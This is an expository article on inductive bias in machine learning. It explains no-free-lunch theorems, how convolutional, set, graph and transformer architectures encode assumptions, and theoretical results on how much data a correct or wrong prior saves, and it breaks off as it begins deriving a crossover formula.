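# Inductive bias and data hunger: when structured models generalise better than flexible ones

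## What is an inductive bias, and why does every learner need one?

A machine-learning system takes examples with their answers and produces a rule for answering new cases. Its inductive bias, or prior, is whatever leads it to produce one rule rather than another when both fit the examples. This bias comes partly from the training procedure and partly from the architecture, the fixed plan of computations whose numerical settings (parameters, or weights) are adjusted during training. A structured model's architecture builds in strong assumptions about the problem, for instance that nearby pixels belong together. A flexible model has few such assumptions and must learn the regularities from data. Researchers have long disputed which of the two generalises better, meaning which gives better answers outside its training data.

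Every learner needs some bias, meaning a basis other than the data for choosing among rules that fit the data equally well. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 4 fits a rule that doubles each number, which makes the next term 8. It also fits a rule that adds 1, then 2, then 3, which makes the next term 7. A fourth term would rule out at least one of these, but infinitely many other rules would still agree on the first four terms and differ on the fifth.

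The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the usual definition in 1980. Gordon and desJardins, in a 1995 article on how learning systems select their biases, quote it: a bias is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from "strict consistency with the instances". The word carries no suggestion of unfairness or error. Mijangos, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues (2025), in *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms*, restate a later version of Mitchell's idea in logic. Let $D$ be the training data, $x$ a new case and $A(x,D)$ the learner's prediction. The bias is then a minimal set of assumptions $B$ such that

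$$(B \wedge D \wedge x) \vdash A(x,D),$$

which means that the prediction follows by deduction from the assumptions, the data and the new case together. If $B$ is "each term is a fixed multiple of the one before", then 1, 2, 4 entails 8. Nobody can write out $B$ in full for a large neural network, but there is always one.

Even a neural network that can represent almost anything has an inductive bias. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function, but many of these functions fit the data, and training ends at one of them, as Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues (2021) explain in *Geometric Deep Learning*. Their example is gradient descent, the standard procedure that adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. On a least-squares problem with more unknowns than equations, it converges to the solution that fits the data with the smallest weights. A bias can therefore be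 hard, excluding some functions, or soft, favouring some functions without excluding any.

### What "no free lunch" implies

The best-known results on this subject are the no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Schaffer proved in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate them with a simple example in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. On each of three mornings, a learner predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only whether it was tasty on the previous mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Each method is perfect on exactly one history and wrong every time on exactly one other. It makes one error on three of the remaining histories and two errors on the other three. Averaged over all eight histories, every method, including the one that always predicts the opposite of what past experience suggests, is right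 half the time.

The same thing happens when the learner classifies bowls by three yes-or-no features, which give eight kinds of bowl. If the training data cover six, there are four ways to label the other two. Any guess about those two labels is fully right under one of the four, half right under two and fully wrong under one.

Wolpert interpreted the no-free-lunch theorem to mean that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the weak point is the average, which gives every possible labelling of the world the same weight. Under that assumption, the label of an unseen bowl is a fair coin toss however many bowls the learner has already tasted. The theorem then shows only that all learners do equally well where there is nothing to learn. Wolpert did not claim that algorithms perform equally well in practice, and *What is important about the No Free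 Lunch theorems?* (2020) emphasises a different formula, in which an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the distribution of problems it is used on.

A weaker claim holds without the equal weighting. For any procedure that maps data alone to conclusions, there is some situation in which it does badly while another procedure does well, so no universal learner exists. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods were never meant to be universal. They take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules, and their guarantees are relative to that set. Whether a learner made good use of its assumptions is therefore a separate question from whether the assumptions were true.

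The no free lunch theorems do not imply that each problem needs its own specially built learner, although people often draw that conclusion. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) give evidence against it in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The chance that a random string compresses by even 20 bits is at most about one in half a million. Real datasets compress heavily, so they are very different from the typical case in the theorem. Goldblum and colleagues also reshaped tables about advertising clicks and airline delays into small images and trained image networks on them. The networks generalised even though the tables had no spatial structure, and a bound derived from the compression argument accounted for most of their performance. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch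 versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, had already argued on theoretical grounds that a single bias, towards simplicity, could serve all interesting problems. A preference for simplicity is still a bias, so the theorems do establish that every learner needs one. They leave open whether it should be a specific assumption about images or molecules or a general preference for short descriptions.

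### Ten bits

A small example shows why a learner needs a specific assumption. Suppose each input is a string of ten bits, and a rule assigns yes or no to every string. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ strings, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. A learner that treats all of these rules as equally plausible must see every string to identify the right rule, because even after 1,023 different examples the last string could be either yes or no.

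If we assume that the order of the bits does not matter, the answer can depend only on the number of ones, which has eleven possible values, from 0 to 10. This leaves $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ possible rules, and one example for each count is enough to identify the correct one. The learner therefore needs only eleven well-chosen strings instead of all 1,024. Randomly drawn strings are a little less efficient, because the all-zeros string turns up on average only once in 1,024 draws. Even so, after 100 random draws, a learner that ignores order can determine the answer for about 99% of all strings on average, compared with about 9% for a learner that only memorises.

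The same assumption makes some very simple rules impossible to learn, such as whether the first bit is 1. The strings 1000000000 and 0100000000 contain the same number of ones but need different answers, so an order-blind learner must get one of them wrong however much data it has. At best, it can answer yes when most of the bits are ones, which is right for 638 of the 1,024 strings. An assumption that the true pattern violates, even partly, is called a misspecified prior.

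### Assumptions an architecture can hold

Practical architectures make the same bargain with larger inputs. Consider a layer of a neural network that turns a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels into another grid of the same size. If every output depends on every pixel, the layer is fully connected and has 100 million weights. Locality is the assumption that small neighbourhoods of the input are enough to compute each output. If each output depends only on a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, 90,000 weights remain. Weight sharing means using the same learned parameters at every position, and it brings the number down to nine. The two together make a convolution:

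$$y_{u,v} = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} w_{a,b}\, x_{u+a,\,v+b}.$$

A convolutional layer slides the same small grid of weights $w$ across the whole image $x$, and a convolutional network stacks many of these layers. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) explains that this suits photographs because neighbouring pixels vary together, the correlation weakens with distance, and the statistics are much the same across the picture.

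Weight sharing gives the network a symmetry. Write $g$ for some transformation, such as a shift or a rotation. A function $f$ is invariant if its output stays the same when the input changes by $g$, and equivariant if its output changes in step:

$$f(gx) = f(x) \quad \text{(invariant)}, \qquad f(gx) = g f(x) \quad \text{(equivariant)}.$$

When a cat moves across a picture, the label "cat" should stay the same (invariance) and an outline of the cat should move with it (equivariance). When a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate too. Convolution is equivariant to shifts, and averaging its output over all positions makes the result invariant, although the symmetry is only approximate at the edges of a real image. Which transformations to include depends on the task. Bronstein and colleagues give the example of a tissue slide, which means the same thing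 when mirrored because a technician may put it under the microscope either way up, whereas a mirrored road sign may mean something different. A model can also learn a symmetry through data augmentation, which trains it on transformed copies of the examples and leaves the architecture unchanged.

Order is another thing a model can ignore. Battaglia and colleagues imagine predicting the centre of mass of a solar system from a list of its planets. The order of the list is irrelevant, but a fully connected network has no way of knowing that, and ten planets have 3,628,800 orderings. Permutation invariance is the property that the output does not depend on the order in which the elements appear. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proved that when the elements come from a countable collection, every permutation-invariant function has the form

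$$f(X) = \rho\Big(\sum_{x \in X} \phi(x)\Big).$$

*Deep Sets* proves that any function that ignores the order of its inputs can be computed by transforming each element with the same function $\phi$, adding up the results and applying a second function $\rho$ to the sum. When the elements can be any real number, the proof covers only sets of a fixed size. The ten-bit learner is a special case in which $\phi$ leaves each bit as it is, the sum is the number of ones, and $\rho$ is a table with eleven entries, one for each possible sum.

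A single sum is too crude for predicting where each planet will go next, since every planet pulls on every other. Message passing handles this. It works on a graph, a set of nodes with edges between some of them, and updates each node $i$ from its neighbours $N(i)$:

$$x_i' = f\Big(x_i,\ \sum_{j \in N(i)} g(x_i, x_j)\Big).$$

First $g$ computes a message for each neighbour, here the pull of planet $j$ on planet $i$. Then the node adds up its messages, and $f$ combines the total with the node's own state. All nodes use the same $f$ and $g$. After $m$ rounds, information has travelled at most $m$ edges. The choice of edges is itself an assumption. For example, someone who leaves out the edges between the moons of different planets assumes that the forces between those moons are small enough to neglect.

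Attention replaces the fixed neighbourhood with weights that depend on content:

$$h_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v(x_j), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q(x_i)\cdot k(x_j)}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

Here $q$, $k$ and $v$ are learned projections, $d$ is the length of the vectors, and the softmax turns raw scores into positive weights that add up to one. Every element can use information from every other, and training determines which links matter. The transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, alternates attention layers with layers that process each element separately.

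### How flexible is a transformer?

The transformer is the standard example of a flexible model, yet its attention formula contains a strong assumption, because nothing in it refers to the positions of $i$ and $j$. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) states as a theorem that, without any positional signal, a transformer is permutation-equivariant, meaning that shuffling its input shuffles its output in the same way and changes nothing else. It would compute the same vector for "dog" in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". Bronstein and colleagues therefore classify the transformer as a graph network on a complete graph, where every node has an edge to every other. Designers restore word order by adding position codes to the inputs, and the usual wave-shaped codes amount to an assumption that the inputs lie on a regular grid.

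The theorem needs one qualification. Models that generate text normally use causal attention, in which each word can draw only on itself and the words before it. This restriction already breaks the symmetry, as *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) recounts. In the experiments in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022), causal language models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters learned roughly where each word stood without any position codes, although they always predicted text slightly worse than models that had them. Models trained to fill in blanks, which can draw on words on both sides, did not learn these positions. The causal restriction is itself a prior, because it amounts to assuming that the elements come in a definite order, as Mijangos and colleagues prove.

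Flexibility is a matter of degree. A transformer assumes less than a convolutional network about which parts of an image belong together. It assumes more than a fully connected network, which has separate weights for every position. Comparing a "structured" model with a "flexible" one means comparing two sets of assumptions, so it is useful to identify what each model assumes.

### Kinds of "unseen"

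"Generalising to unseen data" can mean at least five things, and a prior that guarantees success at one of them may be useless for another. The table uses the earlier example of the order-blind learner, in the case where the true rule ignores order.

| What is new | With ten bits | What ignoring order contributes |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh sample from the same source | Another random string of ten bits | Far fewer examples needed |
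| A transformed input | A training string with its bits shuffled | The same answer, guaranteed |
| A larger input | A string of twelve bits | Nothing for counts of 11 and 12, which never occurred in training |
| A new combination of known parts | "Is the count both even and above five?", after separate training on each half | No method for joining the two |
| A changed process | The rule itself is different next month | No protection |

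Standard learning theory and the no-free-lunch theorems mostly concern the first row. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish what those theorems cover from failures on a different kind of data.

The third row is the easiest to misread, because a model that accepts larger inputs may still get them wrong. A sum accepts any number of terms and a message-passing rule runs on a graph of any size, so these models always produce an output, but whether it is correct depends on how $\rho$, $f$ and $g$ behave on values outside their training range. The fourth row is what Battaglia and colleagues call combinatorial generalisation. Their everyday example is a traveller who manages a trip to a new city by combining familiar routines, such as taking a plane and finding a restaurant.

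Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Sometimes only the inputs change, as when a model trained on daylight photographs is used on photographs taken at night, but the correct labels stay the same. In other cases the correct label for a given input changes too. Non-stationarity, a change over time in the process that generates the data, can cause either kind of shift. A symmetry built into a model helps with a shift only if the shift is one of the transformations in that symmetry.

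### The dispute

The best-known argument against building knowledge into learning systems is Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which draws on the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers in these fields began by programming in their own understanding of the problem. This helped at first, then stopped helping, and the breakthroughs eventually came from search and learning, general methods that could use ever more computation. Because computation keeps getting cheaper, Sutton considers effort spent on encoding knowledge wasted. He includes space, objects and symmetries among the things designers should leave out, because the world is endlessly complex and a system should discover that complexity for itself.

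The record Sutton describes is real, but it is stronger evidence against some kinds of prior than others. The chess and speech programs encoded human beliefs about how people play or listen, whereas a shift symmetry is a property of the problem. Sutton himself notes that modern vision networks keep "convolution and certain kinds of invariances". General methods also succeed partly because of the hardware they run on. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the transformer's lead over other graph networks partly to a "hardware lottery". Attention reduces to large dense matrix multiplications, which current chips do very fast, while message passing over sparse graphs uses those chips poorly.

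Battaglia and colleagues argue the opposite, though they concede that giving up sample efficiency for flexibility is rational when data and computing power are cheap, and that a mismatched bias can hurt performance. Their argument rests on the fourth row of the table. People understand new situations as arrangements of familiar objects and relations, and a model that applies one shared rule to every object and another to every relation can in principle do the same. They propose combining hand-engineering and learning rather than choosing between them, with the designer supplying the form of the computation and training filling in the rules.

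Bronstein and colleagues see the number of dimensions as the main problem. Suppose a learner assumes only that the target function is smooth. With $d$ input variables, space divides into $2^d$ quadrants, and a smooth function can have a bump in each one that points up or down independently of the others. The learner therefore has to sample most of the quadrants. At $d = 100$ there are more than $10^{30}$ of them, and even a small photograph has thousands of variables. The learner must therefore exploit some regularity beyond smoothness, and Bronstein and colleagues propose the symmetries of the physical world as the natural source. The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't rule out a learner that finds the regularity without a designer's help. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, takes roughly that position and recommends a flexible set of functions with a soft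 preference for simple ones that fit the data.

Much of this disagreement is about how error falls as training data grows. The sample complexity of a model is the number of training examples it needs to reach a given error. Over a wide range, error often falls roughly as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $\beta$ is the scaling exponent. (The same term applies when error falls with parameters or computation.) A structured model with a good prior starts with lower error than a flexible one. If both have the same exponent, the structured model's error stays lower by the same factor at every data size, and Sutton's lesson fails for that problem. If the flexible model's error falls faster, or the structured model's error levels off because its prior is slightly false, the two curves meet at a crossover size, the amount of training data beyond which the flexible model is better.

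## How much data does a correct prior save?

Convolutional networks usually need far fewer images than fully connected ones to reach the same accuracy. This gap must come from the architecture and the training algorithm together, because a wide enough fully connected network can represent any convolutional one if its unneeded weights are zero and the others have the same values at every position. An unrestricted training algorithm could therefore turn the fully connected network into a convolutional one and would then need no more data. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) point out in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient Than Fully-Connected Nets?* that many of the usual methods for proving that a learner needs a lot of data cannot establish this gap, since they ignore the training algorithm.

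Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, trained both kinds of network at several depths and widths on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The convolutional networks were clearly more accurate whatever the number of weights, and having many weights did not lower accuracy, so the number of weights is not a good explanation for their advantage either.

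### Why a fully connected network cannot use the pixel grid

Li and colleagues treat an image as a list of $d$ numbers, or a point in $d$-dimensional space. Rotating the data means rotating that whole space, not turning the picture on its side. Each new pixel value is a mixture of all the old ones, so the result looks like static, but the distances and angles between data points stay the same.

Suppose two people fit the same linear rule $w \cdot x$ by gradient descent. One uses the original data. The other uses data rotated by a matrix $U$ and starts from the rotated weights $Uw_0$. With step size $\eta$, each update is

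$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_i (w_t \cdot x_i - y_i)\, x_i .$$

The number in brackets depends only on a dot product, which rotation leaves unchanged, and the update adds multiples of the data points to the weights. So if the second person's weights are $Uw_t$ before a step, they are $Uw_{t+1}$ after it, and the two sets of weights stay related by the same rotation throughout training. Both people also make the same predictions on every new case, because $Uw \cdot Ux = w \cdot x$.

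The same reasoning applies to a deep fully connected network. Each unit in its first layer computes a dot product with the input, so the later layers receive the same numbers in both runs. The second person does not need to rotate the starting weights if they are drawn at random from a normal distribution, because they have no preferred direction and the rotated and unrotated versions are equally likely.

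A fully connected network trained this way therefore does exactly as well on the scrambled images as on the originals. Scrambling destroys the pixel grid, so the network cannot have been relying on it. A convolutional network does rely on the grid, because each filter covers a small patch, and after the rotation every patch holds a mixture of the whole picture. The fully connected network needs more data because it has to be able to learn every rotated version of its task.

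Li and colleagues begin with a small example. Each input has $d$ coordinates, all zero except one, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is the sign of that coordinate. By the rotation argument, the network's prediction for a new point can depend only on that point's dot products with the training points. With fewer than $d/2$ training examples, there is at least an even chance that the new point's non-zero coordinate was zero in every training example. All the dot products are then zero, so the prediction is unrelated to the label and wrong half the time. The overall error rate is therefore at least one in four. A model that shares a single weight across all coordinates would need only one example to fix that weight's sign.

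This gives a gap of order $d$ against a constant. The main theorem gives order $d^2$. The input is now $2d$ independent numbers from a normal distribution, and the label depends on which half has the larger sum of squares:

$$h(u, v) = \mathrm{sign}\big(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert v \rVert^2\big),$$

where $u$ is the first half of the input, $v$ is the second half, and $\lVert u \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of the numbers in $u$.

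Any rotation-invariant learner needs on the order of $d^2$ examples to push its error below a certain constant, whereas the number a two-layer convolutional network needs depends on the desired accuracy but not on $d$.

The proof counts how many rules the learner must be able to tell apart. The normal distribution looks the same from every direction, so a learner that learns this rule well must do equally well on every rotated copy of it, with inputs drawn from the same distribution. The rotated copies include a separate rule for every $d \times d$ rotation matrix, and specifying such a matrix takes $d(d-1)/2$ numbers, or 499,500 when $d = 1{,}000$. Each label carries at most one bit, so the number of labels has to grow with $d^2$. The convolutional network avoids this growth because its layers can square the values and add them up within each half, so it only has to learn which half counts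 as positive.

An older argument by Andrew Ng also shows that some task is hard for a fully connected network, but the task may differ for each training procedure. Here, a single task is hard for all procedures that are unaffected by rotation. These include gradient descent with momentum, with any schedule of step sizes and with a penalty on the squared weights.

Li and colleagues also tested the prediction on networks that had to classify 32 by 32 pixel images by whether the first colour channel had a larger sum of squares than the second. Convolutional networks with only ten channels per hidden layer consistently beat fully connected ones with thousands of units per layer. This happened with both random noise and CIFAR-10 photographs, so the effect does not depend on normally distributed inputs, though the labelling rule is still artificial.

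The popular training methods Adam and AdaGrad fall outside the main theorem because they adjust the step size separately for each weight, which makes them depend on the choice of coordinates. But they are unaffected by the order of the coordinates. For these methods, Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional image of $d$ pixels, two of them white, and the task is to tell whether the white pixels are adjacent or have one black pixel between them. A learner that is unaffected by pixel order needs at least $d/10$ examples to reach an error of 25%, which is at least 100 examples for a 1,000-pixel image. After nine examples, a two-layer convolutional network that fits its training data has a 99% probability of making no errors.

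### Separating locality from weight sharing

A convolution combines locality with weight sharing, and these results do not show how much each contributes. A locally connected network helps to separate them because each of its units covers a small patch, as in a convolutional network, but every patch has its own weights.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz constructed a task on which a convolutional network's advantage comes entirely from locality. The label of an $n$-bit string depends on $k$ consecutive bits at a fixed but unknown place. When $k$ is about $\log n$, gradient descent on a convolutional network learns the task in reasonable (polynomial) time. A fully connected network of reasonable size gets stuck at the start if the label is the parity of the $k$ bits, that is, whether an even or odd number of them have a given value. Its first layer starts out symmetric, so it treats neighbouring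 bits like any other set of $k$ bits. With $n = 100$ and $k = 7$, there are 16 billion such sets. The theorem then limits the squared size of the initial gradient in the first layer to less than $10^{-8}$ per hidden unit on average, which gives gradient descent almost no information about how to improve. The obstacle is computation rather than data, because this gradient is already an average over all possible inputs and more data would not help.

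Malach and Shalev-Shwartz note that a locally connected network does as well as a convolutional one on this task, because the pattern never moves. In photographs it does move, since a cat can be anywhere in the frame. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) built a task with a moving pattern in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*. An image consists of $k$ patches of $d$ numbers each. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed signal with a plus or minus sign, and random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ covers the whole image. The label is the sign of the signal. The learner doesn't know what the signal looks like or where it will appear.

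The table gives the number of examples each network needs to reach a fixed error, leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor of $\sigma^2$. The last column gives this number for 64 patches of 12 numbers each, such as a 16 by 16 pixel colour image cut into 2 by 2 squares.

| Network | Built-in assumptions | Examples needed | $k = 64$, $d = 12$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Neither | At least $k^2 d$ | 49,152 |
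| Locally connected | Locality | Between $kd$ and $k(k+d)$ | 768 to 4,864 |
| Convolutional | Locality and weight sharing | At most $k + d$ | 76 |

A fully connected network has to find a separate direction in $kd$ dimensions for the signal in each patch, and knowing one barely helps it find the others. Each direction takes about $kd$ examples with the signal in the relevant patch, and only one example in $k$ has it there, so the total is $k \times kd$. The locally connected network has the patch boundaries built in, so it has to find $k$ directions in only $d$ dimensions each, which takes at least about $k \times d$ examples. In the convolutional network, every example helps to train the same $d$ weights wherever the signal is, so one would expect a total of about $d$. Lahoti and colleagues get $k + d$ and attribute the extra $k$ to their analysis of gradient descent.

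In the worked case, locality cuts the data requirement by a factor of between 10 and 64, weight sharing cuts it by another factor in the same range, and together they cut it by a factor of about 650. The constants are unknown, so the actual requirement may differ from 76 examples. The formulas are more informative about growth. If the number of patches doubles, the fully connected network needs four times as much data, while the convolutional network needs at most twice as much.

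Lahoti and colleagues designed this task partly because it is closer to real vision than comparing the two halves of an image. It is still very simple: each image has one signal, which always looks the same apart from its sign and the noise, and never straddles two patches. They leave images with several signals to later work.

### Symmetry as extra data

Weight sharing is one way to build in a symmetry. The more general results are about groups, which are sets of transformations, such as shifts, rotations or reorderings, that one can combine and undo without leaving the set.

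Older theory gave upper bounds on the error of models with and without a symmetry, and the bound was lower with it. This does not prove that the error itself is lower, because ordinary training might find a nearly symmetric rule anyway. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, closed this gap for linear models. Their starting point applies to any predictor $f$. Averaging its predictions over all the transformations in the group gives a symmetric predictor $\bar f$, and what is left over is $f^\perp = f - \bar f$. If the true rule is symmetric, and transforming the inputs does not change how likely they are, then

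$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \bar f(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f^\perp(X)^2\big].$$

The left-over part therefore only adds error. Under these conditions, averaging a trained model's predictions over transformed copies of each test input never increases its average error, and reduces it unless the model was already symmetric.

For linear regression with $d$ normally distributed inputs, $n$ examples and noise variance $\sigma^2$, Elesedy and Zaidi calculate the expected benefit exactly. When $n > d+1$ and the output should be invariant, it is

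$$\sigma^2\, \frac{\dim A}{n - d - 1},$$

where $\dim A$ is the number of dimensions that the symmetry removes from the space of linear rules. Take ten inputs and 50 examples. If the order of the inputs does not matter, all ten weights must be equal, so nine of the ten dimensions disappear and the benefit is $9/39$, or about $0.23\sigma^2$. If the only symmetry is that flipping the sign of the first input changes nothing, one dimension disappears and the benefit is about $0.03\sigma^2$. Ordinary least squares has an error of $10/39$, about $0.26\sigma^2$, on top of the unavoidable noise. The first symmetry removes nine-tenths of this and the second removes one-tenth.

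These proportions are the same for every $n$ above $d + 1$, so on a linear problem a correct symmetry lowers the error by a constant factor, although the absolute difference shrinks as data accumulates. With fewer examples than inputs, the symmetric model is better even without noise, because the data leave some directions undetermined and the symmetry determines some of them.

Most targets are not linear. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, analyse a much richer class of functions using kernel ridge regression. This method predicts the value at a new point as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training points, with a penalty that keeps the fitted function smooth. In certain regimes neural networks behave like kernel methods, which is why the result is relevant to them too. The error beyond the unavoidable noise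 is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2\, \mathrm{vol}(M/G)}{n}\right)^{s/(s+d/2)} .$$

Here $M$ is the space of possible inputs and $G$ is the group. Merging inputs that are equivalent under $G$ gives the space $M/G$, which has volume $\mathrm{vol}(M/G)$ and dimension $d$. For example, if $M$ is a circle and $G$ contains only the identity and a reflection, each point merges with its mirror image, leaving a semicircle of half the length. The exponent $s$ measures how smooth the target is, roughly by counting its derivatives. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also prove a matching lower bound, so no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor on the hardest invariant targets.

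A finite group divides the volume by the number of transformations it contains, which has the same effect on the formula as multiplying $n$ by that number. One example should therefore be worth that many examples, and researchers can test this by building in groups of different sizes. The factor is 1,024 for images of 32 by 32 pixels with all possible shifts, and $10!$, or 3,628,800, for sets of ten elements in any order.

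A continuous group, such as all rotations, also lowers the dimension. Specifying the positions of three atoms takes nine numbers, but if the molecule's location and orientation don't matter, the three distances between the atoms are enough. In general, the dimension for $m$ points in space drops from $3m$ to $3m - 6$. Because the dimension $d$ appears in the exponent, the error falls faster as data grows. With $s = 5$, the exponent for three atoms rises from $5/9.5$ to $5/6.5$, or from about 0.53 to 0.77. Reducing the error by a factor of ten then takes about 20 times as much data instead of about 80 times.

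With a finite symmetry, the flexible and structured models have the same scaling exponent, and the structured model keeps a constant-factor lead. With a continuous symmetry, the structured model has a better exponent, so its lead grows with more data. These rates are for kernel methods, and the exponents of trained networks on molecules and physics data have to be measured.

### Why the full gain can arrive late

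In theory, ignoring the order of ten elements can reduce the data needed by a factor of 3.6 million, but the saving is usually smaller at realistic sample sizes. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, study kernel methods whose inputs lie on a sphere and whose symmetries are reorderings of the coordinates. They also find a saving equal to the size of the symmetry group, but only in the limit of very large datasets.

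The reason is that a learner with little data can fit only the simple parts of the target. The target can be split into polynomials of degree one, two, three and so on. At each degree, the saving is the number of independent polynomials divided by the number of those that have the symmetry. With ten inputs there are ten independent linear functions, and only the sum of the inputs ignores their order, so the saving at degree one is a factor of ten. At degree two it is 54, and at degree three it is 105. The ratio approaches 3,628,800 only at very high degrees, which matter only once there is enough data to fit them.

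The full gain arrives sooner when the reorderings mix the inputs more thoroughly. Swapping two inputs out of twelve leaves the other ten in place, and groups that contain many such mild reorderings reach their full gain slowly. The group of shifts, which move all the inputs round together, gets close to its full gain sooner. Bietti and colleagues tested this in simulations with twelve inputs divided into blocks, allowing shifts within each block. Six blocks of two give a group with 64 members, and two blocks of six give one with 36. With up to 5,000 training examples, the improvement came later for the larger group.

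Bietti and colleagues also show that a finite symmetry does not remove the problem of high dimension. For a target with bounded slope but no further smoothness, the error falls roughly as $n^{-2/(d+1)}$, with or without the symmetry. With twelve inputs, halving the error therefore takes about 90 times as much data. This limits the proposal by Bronstein and colleagues that symmetry is the natural escape from the curse of dimensionality. Symmetry under reorderings or shifts can make a dataset as useful as one many times its size, but it does not change the exponent. Bietti and colleagues suggest that learning efficiently from such data needs further assumptions, such as local connections or a hierarchy of parts.

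### Measuring a prior in bits

All of these results compare particular pairs of models. One can also ask how much prior information a task demands of any model. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, define this as the information required to generalise well minus the information that the training data supply. Formally, they pick a large space of candidate rules and compute

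$$I = -\log_2 P(\text{the rule generalises} \mid \text{the rule fits the training data}).$$

The task needs one bit of prior information if half the rules that fit the data also generalise, and about ten bits if only one in a thousand does.

In the earlier problem of labelling ten-bit strings, there are $2^{1024}$ possible rules, so identifying the right one takes 1,024 bits of information. Each new labelled string supplies one bit, so after 100 different strings the learner still needs 924. Assuming that the order of the bits does not matter leaves $2^{11}$ rules. This assumption supplies 1,013 bits, and eleven well-chosen examples supply the rest. Here, each bit the assumption supplies replaces one labelled example.

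The measure is much harder to estimate precisely for real tasks. The 2023 paper takes almost all functions on the data as candidates, excluding only those that vary too rapidly, and estimates an upper bound of about $10^{16}$ bits for MNIST (handwritten digits), $10^{32}$ for CIFAR-10 and $10^{41}$ for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. These numbers are far larger than the size of any network that solves the tasks, and Boopathy and colleagues say that the measure "is not designed to be quantitatively precise". The trends are more useful. The requirement grows exponentially with the number of independent ways in which the inputs can vary, but much more slowly with the level of detail in each. Adding training images to ImageNet lowered the estimate, but it stayed large even when the number of images grew by many orders of magnitude, because in such a broad space of functions an example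 only constrains the answer for inputs very close to it.

The following year, Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, replaced the upper bound with a direct estimate. They sample many rules that fit the training data, fit a curve to the distribution of their test errors and use it to estimate, in bits, how rare a good rule is. For CIFAR-10, the estimate is 2,670 bits if the rules come from a broad kernel method, but 327 bits if they are trained fully connected networks with nine layers. For MNIST, it drops from 2,568 bits to 38. They conclude that using a neural network at all supplies more of the prior than the choice of architecture.

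The fall from $10^{32}$ to 327 comes partly from better estimation and partly from a different set of candidates, so the number of bits a task requires depends on which rules are considered. The method for scoring individual architectures also gives some odd results. It assigns AlexNet, a convolutional network, zero bits on CIFAR-10, meaning that typical fully connected networks would do at least as well. This is hard to reconcile with the clear advantage that Malach and Shalev-Shwartz found for convolutional networks on the same images.

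The measure usefully separates how much a prior excludes from how much the excluded rules mattered. A tightly constrained model does not necessarily supply more relevant information than a loosely constrained one. In the 2023 estimates, a vision transformer supplied slightly more on ImageNet than a convolutional network, although it has fewer built-in assumptions about space. The score follows directly from test accuracy, so it does not explain this result.

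### What the theorems assume

The results on sample complexity depend on a prior that is exactly or almost exactly true. In Lahoti and colleagues' task, the signal always lies inside one of the patches the network was built for. Tahmasebi and Jegelka's factor of 1,024 for images requires the label to stay the same however the image is shifted, with wrap-around, so that an object leaving the picture on the right comes back in on the left. Elesedy and Zaidi's result requires both the rule and the inputs to be symmetric. Symmetric inputs are a reasonable assumption for tissue slides but not for photographs of streets, where rotated views are much rarer than upright ones.

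The models in these theorems are also simpler than the ones people use. The convolutional networks in the proofs of Li and colleagues and of Lahoti and colleagues have a single hidden layer. Elesedy and Zaidi's exact formula is for linear regression. The kernel results assume a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, whereas a deep network learns its own features and could in principle learn part of a symmetry that way. The theorems therefore show that large savings are possible and which properties of a task the savings depend on, but they do not predict the saving for a modern network on real data.

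Bietti and colleagues relax the requirement of exactness somewhat by also considering targets that change only slightly when a small deformation moves the inputs, as a handwritten 7 remains a 7 when written a little crookedly. The number of such deformations grows exponentially with the number of inputs, while the number of plain shifts grows only linearly, so the potential saving is much larger. However, their deformations rearrange pixels without stretching the image, an effect they compare to local shuffling.

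## What does a wrong prior cost?

A slightly false prior can still save data, but it leaves some error that no amount of data can remove. A simple model shows how the two effects trade off. Suppose that after $n$ training examples

$$\text{structured error} = b + \frac{s}{n}, \qquad \text{flexible error} = \frac{f}{n}.$$

Here $b$ is the error that the false assumption makes unavoidable. The numbers $s$ and $f$ reflect how much each model has to learn from data, so $s$ is smaller than $f$. Setting the two errors equal gives the crossover size:

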